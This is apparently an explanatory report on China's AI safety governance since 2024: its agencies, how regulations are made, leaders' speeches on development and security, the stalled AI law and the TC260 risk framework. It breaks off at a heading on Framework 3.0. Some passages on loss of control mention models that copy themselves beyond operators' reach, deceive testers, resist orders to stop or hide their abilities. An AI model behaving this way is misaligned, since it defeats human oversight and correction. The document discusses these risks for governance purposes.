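# China's approach to AI safety governance and its dialogue with other countries since 2024

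## Terms, Chinese institutions and the situation at the start of 2024

China's system of AI safety governance consists of the laws, technical standards, official guidance and institutions through which the Chinese state tries to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Until 2023 it dealt mainly with what algorithms show to Chinese internet users. Since 2024 Chinese officials have also named, in published documents, dangers from the most advanced systems themselves, including loss of human control, models that deceive people and systems that improve their own design. In the same period China has set up a counterpart to Western governments' AI safety institutes, hosted foreign experts for talks and, in 2026, reopened government talks on AI with the United States. Participants in these talks use many of the same terms but do not always mean the same things by them.

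### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and to narrower systems that could do similar harm. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are, because newer ones are more capable.

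Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. It can arise through misuse, such as using a model to design a pathogen, or through the AI's own behaviour. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a model that copied itself to servers beyond its operators' reach.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it or add safeguards later, but nobody can recall published weights, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards out of a private copy.

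The most troublesome term is the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, protection against enemies and threats to the state. English is one of the few languages to separate the two, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). In 2018 Xi Jinping said that China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, a phrase that senior officials have often repeated. If *anquan* is translated as "safe", the phrase means that engineers should build systems that do not fail and that people can stop; if it is translated as "secure", the phrase means that the state should keep the technology out of hostile hands and under its own authority. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged from the context that in the earlier years leaders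 had national security and sovereign control in mind more than the technical safety of the systems (*China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, 2024).

Official translations do not settle whether a Chinese text means safety or security. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued in September 2024, has "safety" in its title and "equal emphasis on development and security" among its first principles. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is harsher, arguing that parts of what the Chinese state means by safe AI are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, because the party's political goals come first. Chinese policy uses both meanings, often in one document, and only the surrounding text can show which one an official intends.

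### Who does what in China

The table draws on two surveys of the field. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is a briefing from mid-2026. For *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the think tank IAPS looked for Chinese equivalents of the Western AI safety institutes.

| Body | What it is | Part in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet regulator of party and state | Drafts the main binding AI rules; oversees online content, algorithms and public AI services |
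| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity | Writes technical standards and, under CAC guidance, the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial ministry | Sets industrial policy and technical standards; houses CAICT, a think tank that tests AI models |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research ministry | Funds research and issues ethical principles; has sent vice ministers to AI summits |
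| Foreign Ministry | Diplomatic service | Represents China in international AI talks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed laboratories | Develop AI, study its risks and meet foreign scientists |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | University institute | Advises on policy and takes part in expert diplomacy |

The CAC, created in 2014, is both a party and a government body. China Media Project places it directly under the party's Central Propaganda Department, while the Asia Society places it under a separate party commission for cyberspace. These accounts are closer than they appear, because Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The agency's first task was to control online content, and that is still its main task. It had little technical knowledge when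 it began to regulate algorithms, and it relied heavily on outside experts.

Much of that expertise reaches the CAC through TC260. After its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to write new binding law, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee's yearly Framework as how the agency keeps its influence. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group solely for AI safety. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. His deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for security evaluation, so the group represents both senses of *anquan*, safety and security.

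The circle of advisers is small. Xue Lan, the founding dean of the Tsinghua institute, also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, attached to MOST. The Foreign Ministry relies on the same institute for expertise it lacks in-house.

### From an expert's idea to a standard and a rule

Chinese AI regulations usually begin with a problem rather than an order from the top. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes the process as a funnel. An event creates the problem, and the outlook of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party determines how officials understand it. Scholars, companies and journalists then debate remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of these into law. Ideas often return to earlier stages before they become law.

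The rule on deepfakes (realistic images or sounds made with AI) illustrates the steps. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a television drama, which went viral. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), the CAC had an industry alliance form a technical committee early that year, under CAICT's leadership, to study AI and online content. The committee held workshops with academics and companies, collected examples of deepfake software and began drafting tests for detection tools. In November 2019 the CAC issued a first, vague rule, probably in haste after an outcry over a face-swapping app.

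Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, had its own plans for AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific label and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a phrase that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The CAC used the phrase in the title of a draft regulation in January 2022, though Sheehan could not establish how it got there. The change of term may have worked against Tencent's interests, because the regulation covered generated text and image editing as well as face swaps.

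One bureau inside the CAC leads the drafting. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to write passages. The text goes to the agency's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public for comment, and the ministries see a revised version before it becomes final. The CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis regulation in November 2022. A technical standard issued in 2023 specified the watermarks that the regulation required.

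For recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, the standard came before the binding regulation. The same CAICT-led committee drafted technical requirements, which by 2020 had become an official certification for news services, and the regulation followed a year later. A certificate did not give a company full legal protection, but it indicated the direction of the law. Scholars with no official role also influenced the regulation. Sociologists had studied food-delivery riders whose apps set impossible deadlines, a magazine drew on their work in 2020, and after a public outcry the CAC added a clause on riders' pay and rest.

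IAPS found that an early draft of a TC260 document on testing generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and help with biological weapons. When TC260 began to turn the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft left these risks out.

### Why no single body owns frontier risk

Chinese ministries are organized by subject, but frontier AI falls under several of them. One model may write propaganda, find holes in a power company's software, help a chemist and speed up weapons research, which involves the CAC, the police, MIIT and the army. The Asia Society's briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which laboratories and think tanks can test models but cannot order anyone to hold one back, while the bodies that can give such orders have little capacity to test. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate, but it lacks the rank and budget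 to direct the agencies that would have to carry out an agreement.

Xi has added to this since the 2022 party congress by spreading the AI portfolio among several senior leaders instead of giving it to one chain of command, according to the same briefing. Agencies usually get around the problem by making rules jointly. In April 2026, for example, MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures on ethics review for AI research, as reported in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

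The Asia Society finds similar fragmentation in the United States, where the government's main centre for testing models cannot license them and depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The difference that matters for diplomacy is that the American centre is a government office with established access to the leading developers' models, while China has no single equivalent.

### Safety institutes and the three tracks of talks

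That American centre began as an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies, and often tests for, the risks of advanced AI. Testers might check whether a model can help an untrained person make a weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the British institute was meant to build the government's own capacity to run such tests in time for the models due in 2024.

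Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed again in October 2026. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), dates from February 2025 and is a network of existing institutions.

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the meeting of American and Chinese officials on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks are between private experts. Concordia AI, the Tsinghua institute and several Western research groups held one in early 2026, alongside the Munich Security Conference, on how to manage a crisis caused by advanced AI. Track 1.5 talks mix officials and private experts. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state to anything. Experts in Track 2 talks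 can speak more freely than officials and often know more about the technology, but their influence depends on whether officials at home listen to them.

### The position at the start of 2024

China was the first country to put detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. It had three by January 2024:

- **Recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022).** Platforms must promote "mainstream value orientations" and adjust lists of trending topics by hand. Users may switch recommendations off.
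- **Deep synthesis (in force January 2023).** Providers must label generated media, check what users ask for and what the system produces, and keep out "fake news".
- **Generative AI (interim rules, July 2023).** The draft of April 2023 required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that no chatbot could meet. The final text was much less restrictive.

All three required developers to file information about their algorithms with the state. The first two also called for *anquan* assessments, but Sheehan found that these served to keep out politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. They did not test for catastrophic risk. Many Chinese scholars expected a general AI law to follow, because the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced in June 2023 that it would prepare one. In spring 2026, AI Safety in China still described it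 as unclear whether or when such a law would come.

By the start of 2024, official Chinese documents had addressed frontier risk only as a matter of principle. In September 2021, the expert committee attached to MOST issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI under human control. Xi repeated this call in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, giving it the leadership's backing.

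The summit at Bletchley Park in England took place two weeks later, on 1 and 2 November 2023. China sent a group of academics under Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes "fierce opposition" to China's participation. China and 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from frontier models, and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research.

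China's signature is weak evidence of what its leaders believed. The Declaration imposed no new duties, and Chinese officials had often said they feared being shut out of international rule-making. As Sheehan pointed out, signing kept China involved whether or not its leaders shared the Declaration's concerns about AI. Some of the cooperation lasted, and China was among the countries that nominated advisers for the international scientific report on AI safety chaired by Bengio (2026).

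However, China was not part of the summit's more practical agreement. On the second day, ten governments, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies backed a plan to test the next generation of models before and after release. The text refers to work with governments that have "aligned interests".

China also had no institute of its own that could have joined such tests, although it did have the researchers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Concordia AI report, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety in the six months to May 2024. Rumours circulated throughout 2024 that prominent figures were pressing the government to create an institute, while several agencies competed to lead on AI governance.

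## How China's leaders weigh AI development against safety

China's leaders put economic growth and technological self-reliance first in AI policy, and treat safety as a minimum requirement that development must meet. Under the Communist Party's doctrine of "development and security", each depends on the other. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a session that traditionally sets the course of economic reform. In its programme, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the committee promised to ensure that "high-quality development and greater security reinforce each other". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for science and technology, explained the idea by comparing AI to a car on a motorway, saying that drivers who cannot rely on the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence.

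Under this doctrine, technological weakness is a danger to the state. In December 2024 the head of a national security research office at CICIR, a think tank close to the security authorities, published an essay on AI's risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), these included cyberattacks, deepfakes and developing more slowly than other countries. Much of the concern about slow development comes from American export controls on advanced chips. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang named an "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" as a bottleneck, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). A leader who believes that a rival government can cut off the country's computing power will see slower development as a security risk, even if the reason for slowing down is safety.

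The doctrine gives less guidance when development and safety conflict. An official deciding whether a powerful model may go on sale has to favour one over the other, and neither the plenum decision nor the published speeches contain a rule for making that choice.

### What changed in the wording, 2024 to 2026

The plenum decision mentions AI safety in two places. In the chapter on culture, alongside the management of public opinion, the Central Committee promised to improve the mechanisms for "developing and managing" generative AI. This continued the older concern with what people see online. In the chapter on national security, it promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", as part of an item on public hazards that also covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosecurity.

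At Davos six months later, Ding spoke mainly about competition between countries. He called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a danger that is very likely but neglected, and said that China would not take part in a reckless race. Senior officials rarely apply the term to a specific risk. Concordia AI found that when they applied it to finance, concrete government action tended to accompany it. The speech also served China's diplomacy, since Ding wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and warned against AI becoming a "game for the rich".

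Xi Jinping discussed AI development and safety in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials. At such sessions an expert lectures, Xi speaks and state media publish a summary. This was the first on AI since 2018. Most of Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is about how to catch up. Xi asked officials to "face disparities head-on", master high-end chips and basic software, and apply AI throughout industry. In the one paragraph on danger, he said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster lawmaking and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

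Specialists disagreed about how much this paragraph meant. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing about the session in DigiChina's *Forum*, pointed out that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and that documents at this level usually include a sentence or two on safety. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI, systems that match people at most intellectual work). Wagner and Zhou also noted that Xi had described no concrete danger, and concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Their conclusion is the safer reading, because readers cannot tell from a list of general remedies which risks the Politburo had discussed.

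Li Qiang was more open about the tension that July at the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. He said that finding "a balance between development and security" urgently required wider consensus. A balance implies that more of one can mean less of the other, which Ding had denied. The government published only a summary of the speech, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described its main messages as very similar to those of Li's speech a year earlier.

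The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the government presented in March 2026, is the first since chatbots became popular and the United States restricted chip sales, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has described the plan's AI policy chiefly as a source of growth. Its officials said they would use the period to deepen "AI Plus", the drive to spread AI through every industry, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). An NDRC spokesman cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in a national computing network over the five years. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* also quotes him as saying, on safety, that people should direct AI and that it should serve them and treat them well.

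Xi's own language became more specific in July 2026, when he spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of the speech, lists four principles, with open innovation first and risk second. Under the second, Xi asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically about AI. He had raised a similar alarm about future technologies in general in January 2026.

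Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks". Arcesati took "inherent" as a possible sign of concern about flaws in how models are designed rather than in how people use them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or in passing among other governance topics, and that Xi had now given it a prominent place.

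Between 2024 and 2026, China's leaders went from promising oversight to calling AI's risks unprecedented, and finally to naming loss of control as a risk. Their order of priorities did not change, and they kept using the word "controllable", which, like *anquan*, is ambiguous. As Arcesati pointed out, control may mean the party's political control, protection against hackers or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi's speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay in which human control included preserving human judgement and power, a broader concern than AI systems resisting their operators. Xi's speech therefore shows that the party's top leadership now discusses loss of control, but not that he understands it as Western safety researchers do.

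In the same passage on risk, Xi called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials make this complaint about foreign technology restrictions, so even the most explicit warning came with an argument for fewer barriers to Chinese development.

### DeepSeek and the spread of AI

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as the leading American systems, despite using less powerful chips. The release strengthened the case for developing AI quickly. In March 2025 the government's annual work report added references to large models and to "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, but did not mention AI safety. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the State Council issued a plan for AI Plus in August, covering science, industry, consumer services, welfare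 and government. By July 2026 the NDRC was reporting growth of more than 30 per cent in AI-related industries and 2.8 times as much AI computing capacity as a year earlier.

DeepSeek did not persuade the leadership to stake everything on building AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, read the April 2025 session as evidence that Beijing thinks it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely. On that view, the state should make computing power and data easier to obtain and leave the choice of winners mostly to the market. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, cautioned against concluding that the party opposes AGI. She thought officials would accept it if it had economic uses and basic safety mechanisms.

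The success of Chinese models also made it harder for leaders to dismiss frontier safety as a foreign problem. Lu argued that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers considered the safety of the underlying models a distant matter and thought rules on applications were enough. As the models approached the frontier, leaders had more reason to show foreign audiences that they understood the dangers. This fits the timing of Xi's two strongest statements, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the plenum promised AI oversight six months before DeepSeek's success. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

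AI Plus influences which dangers officials notice. A ministry that promotes AI in clinics or factories will see the failures that occur there. Chinese rules still concentrate on applications and impose only modest requirements on the underlying models. Development and safety may conflict most clearly over open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. In July 2026 Xi again encouraged open-source AI, which has brought Chinese developers users around the world. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to give up open-source AI, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Press reports at the time suggested that China might limit foreign access to some open models. Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to keep valuable technology at home.

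### What became of the general AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law to be submitted to the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The 2025 plan omitted it, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs (2025). In March 2025, the NPC promised only further research. A year later its chairman, Zhao Leji, again spoke of research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026).

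A comprehensive AI law returned to the agenda in May 2026, when the State Council's plan for the year included faster work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The NPC's Standing Committee, which passes most laws, asked the relevant bodies to continue research and drafting but set no date for debate. On 3 November an NDRC official promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Three days later the Standing Committee ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, as reported in People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but it did not yet have a domestic AI law to debate.

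China's legislature has dealt with AI piece by piece. It has added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that in August 2026 it began to review a road safety bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended this approach in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). Zhi argued that industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles, whereas a narrow rule can respond quickly to a known problem. Court cases and local experiments also provide experience for a later national law. Zhi thought legislators should wait until they understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well the existing rules work.

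The same interview also contains many of the arguments against this view. Zhi wanted to give the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment more authority by raising them from ministerial regulations to a higher legal rank, and to settle how liability is divided among a system's developers, providers and users. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, thought that a general law should above all specify which body decides which question and by what procedure.

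Dai's point is the most important one for frontier risk. Rules for separate uses work well when the harm comes from the use, as with a badly driven car. But a model that deceives its testers or copies itself may be dangerous before anyone puts it to a particular use, and no single ministry is responsible for it. A general law could assign that responsibility, but it could also pass without mentioning loss of control. Both legislative plans refer to AI's healthy development, and Zhi wanted the law to prioritize innovation and remove obstacles such as unclear data rights.

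### Whether leaders' words commit anyone

The speeches are arguably too general to bind anybody. Leaders name no model, threshold or agency, so a ministry could claim to have carried out almost any of their instructions. Sympathetic readers can also quote the speeches selectively. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes Xi's sentences on loss of control and human control but omits his first principle, faster innovation.

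One argument for taking Chinese leaders' wording seriously is that, unlike a campaign speech elsewhere, it tells officials what to work on. The day after the Third Plenum ended, the party group that runs the NPC's Standing Committee met to study the decision. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) reports that the group told staff to advance the "tasks and initiatives ordered by the Plenum". The decision contains some 300 reform measures with a 2029 deadline, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. The CICIR essay similarly predicted that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the decision included it.

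If the reply is right, a phrase from a leader's speech should later appear in someone's assigned duties. The call for "monitoring, early warning and emergency response" is a good test because it is more concrete than the usual appeal for safe and controllable AI.

| Date | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee | Similar mechanisms, in other words |
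| September 2024 | TC260's Framework 1.0 | Emergency response mechanisms |
| February 2025 | Revised National Emergency Response Plan | AI safety in a list of risks to monitor, with animal epidemics and financial anomalies |
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | The full phrase, as systems to "construct" |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued at the World AI Conference | Risk assessment, sharing of threat information and emergency response |
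| 17 July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | The full phrase, as systems that countries "should put in place" |
| 31 July 2026 | NDRC press conference | Stronger risk monitoring, mentioned with AI's effects on the economy and jobs |

The idea recurs, which gives the reply some support, but the emergency plan, the listed text with the clearest role inside the government, came out two months before Xi used the phrase. Concordia AI traces the plan's mention of AI to the Third Plenum decision, so earlier, vaguer wording from the leadership may still have set the task. ChinaTalk found that the April 2025 summary resembled documents that China's new AI safety association, CnAISDA, had circulated at the Paris AI summit that February. Experts and officials probably supplied the phrase, and Xi's use of it then gave it authority, which would be the usual course for Chinese AI policy.

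There is less evidence that anyone was given a specific task. Concordia AI found no government body responsible for the 2025 Action Plan, which the conference issued under its own name. The emergency plan tells officials to watch for AI risks, but Concordia AI was still waiting for detailed measures on frontier systems when it reviewed the plan. The NDRC's version a year later concerned employment and the economy at least as much as the behaviour of models. An order for a named agency to monitor frontier models, with criteria for raising an alarm, would prove that the phrase had become a task.

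In his 2026 speech, Xi described China's existing work as covering laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles, much as he had in April 2025. He mentioned monitoring, early warning and emergency response only when discussing what all countries should do.

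## China's official risk framework and its revisions from 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has revised every September since 2024, is the fullest official list of the AI risks that concern the Chinese authorities. The committee classifies the risks, matches them with technical measures and gives advice on management. The September 2026 edition is more specific about loss of control than the leaders' speeches. It describes models that keep running after being ordered to stop and models that hide their abilities from testers, and it raises the possibility that self-improving AI will escape human control.

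### Who writes the Framework and what force it has

TC260 publishes the Framework under the CAC's guidance, but other bodies do much of the drafting. CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, organised the work on Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the acknowledgements in that version include Alibaba and Huawei, alongside leading laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government. The official release notice for Framework 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical support centre among the drafters.

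The Framework is not legally binding. The CAC's announcement of the 2025 edition, translated by Geopolitechs, describes it as a "technical document" of the committee. State media sometimes present it as having a higher official status. For example, Lin (2025) wrote in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, a Science and Technology Daily article, that the Chinese government had drafted it.

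The Framework's influence comes mainly through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer reported that some of these standards, on labeling AI-generated content, had taken effect by that October. They compared the Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, but expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would.

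Regulators can also use the text directly. After the release of Framework 3.0, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the Framework is a ruler regulators may use to measure companies, which gives companies a reason to follow it before anyone orders them to. Wen also expected companies that adopt the advice to win more trust from users. The interview appeared in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), and at greater length in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

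The labelling standards are weak evidence that the Framework's warnings about frontier AI will also lead to standards. Labels serve the CAC's oldest concern, which is what people see online, and the deep synthesis regulation already required them. Warnings about catastrophic risk have had less influence on standards. For example, TC260 left long-term risks out of its draft standard on testing generative AI. The CAC and its experts were willing to publish the risks in the Framework, but standards for them may never follow.

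Sheehan and Singer also concluded that TC260 writes the Framework mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. This makes the text better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic declaration would be. The CAC released the 2025 edition during its annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and took a different AI initiative to the United Nations General Assembly a week later. The 2026 edition also came out during Cybersecurity Week. TC260 also seems to have foreign readers in mind. It issues an official English translation with each edition, presents the Framework as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and asks in the 2026 edition for a full role for the World AI Cooperation Organization.

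### From risk to remedy

All three editions follow the same sequence, which the release notice for Framework 3.0 sums up as classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively. The 2026 edition has three classes of risk:

- **Inherent risks** come from defects in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, training data, computing facilities and operating environment. A model that invents facts belongs here, as does one whose training data an attacker has altered.
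- **Application risks** arise when people or organisations put AI to use, whether they make mistakes with it, overuse it or intend harm. Automated cyberattacks are an example.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

In July 2026, Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks". This matches the vocabulary of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose English contents page translates the derivative class of risks as both "secondary" and "derivative". The match supports the reading that by "inherent" Xi meant flaws in the models themselves, although a speechwriter may simply have borrowed the terms.

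Framework 1.0 matches risks with remedies, as its treatment of weapons shows. TC260 listed as an application risk that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its technical measures were to keep sensitive material from these fields out of training data and to better trace how customers ultimately use a system. Its management measures included proposed requirements for particular users and settings. Together, these measures give developers, providers and regulators ways to address the risk.

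The Framework ends with practical guidelines. In the first edition, TC260 arranged them by audience, with separate advice for developers, service providers, users in key fields and the general public. Since 2025 it has arranged them by stage in a system's life, from research through deployment and operation to everyday use. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described the change as a move away from a static list of risks. Geopolitechs counted more than 30 measures in the 2025 guidelines, including a way to restore an earlier version of a model, checks for weaknesses in tools from other suppliers, and operating logs.

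### How the three editions differ

| | 1.0 (9 September 2024) | 2.0 (15 September 2025) | 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent and application | Derivative class added | Same three classes |
| Grading | Proposal to grade AI systems | Five grades of risk, based on three factors | Grading principles kept in an appendix |
| Loss of control | Last item under ethical risks, described as a future danger | A principle of its own; human control placed first in rules for trustworthy AI | Also listed as a fault in present models and a danger from agents |
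| Open-weight models | Flaws that pass from a base model to products built on it | Criminals' training of malicious models added | Removal of safeguards and lack of universal repair; prohibited acts for users |
| Agents and embodied AI | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Listed separately; appendix on managing agent risks |

Geopolitechs called the first edition a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual". This fairly summarizes the added detail but understates how much the 2024 text already contained. Geopolitechs also credits Framework 1.0 with all three risk classes. The text has only two, and it lists changes to the social order and uncontrollable AI under the ethical risks of application. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, correctly dates the third class, derivative risks, to the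 second edition.

The 2024 framework already included loss of control. TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It listed this risk last and did not explain how it could begin. Its measures for ethical risks covered discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety, but none specifically addressed loss of control.

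The main advance in Framework 2.0 was a response to loss of control, which the first edition lacked. It added a fifth principle to the original four, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control. There TC260 asks for a control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers, which cut a system off automatically when it crosses a limit, and "one-click control", which lets an operator stop it at once. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explanatory article that the edition had brought existential risks into policy considerations, though both of Hong's examples, weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, had appeared a year earlier.

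The 2025 edition describes weapons risks better than it addresses them. TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer called this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 also warned that extremists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. Yet one of the main remedies, keeping sensitive data out of training, was unchanged from 2024 and does not address documents that a model retrieves after training.

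According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. TC260 warned that defects in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". As a countermeasure, it proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

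By 2026 the drafters described this risk more precisely, acknowledging that users of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. They also criticise closed models, because the developer alone designs the safeguards and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. Treating the two kinds of model evenly suits a country whose developers publish many of their weights. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that these developers promote open models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. Wen's interviewer on state television said Framework 3.0 draws red lines for people who download and use open models. Because the framework is voluntary, these prohibitions on users' conduct depend on a regulator or a software licence for enforcement.

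The 2025 edition expanded its coverage of social harms in the derivative class of risks. In 2024 TC260 had written vaguely about AI changing traditional views of employment. A year later it predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. It also added pressure on energy and other resources, emotional dependence on humanlike systems, and the loss of people's ability to learn and create for themselves. The edition covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expected political control of content to remain the party's top concern among them.

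Some smaller wording changes suggest a shift towards safety in the sense of preventing accidents. The precaution principle in the first edition named threats to national security, the public interest and individuals' rights. Framework 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development. The 2024 general principles included protecting "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but the 2026 principles do not include that phrase. However, innovation is the first priority in both.

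### Agents, shutdown and self-improvement in Framework 3.0

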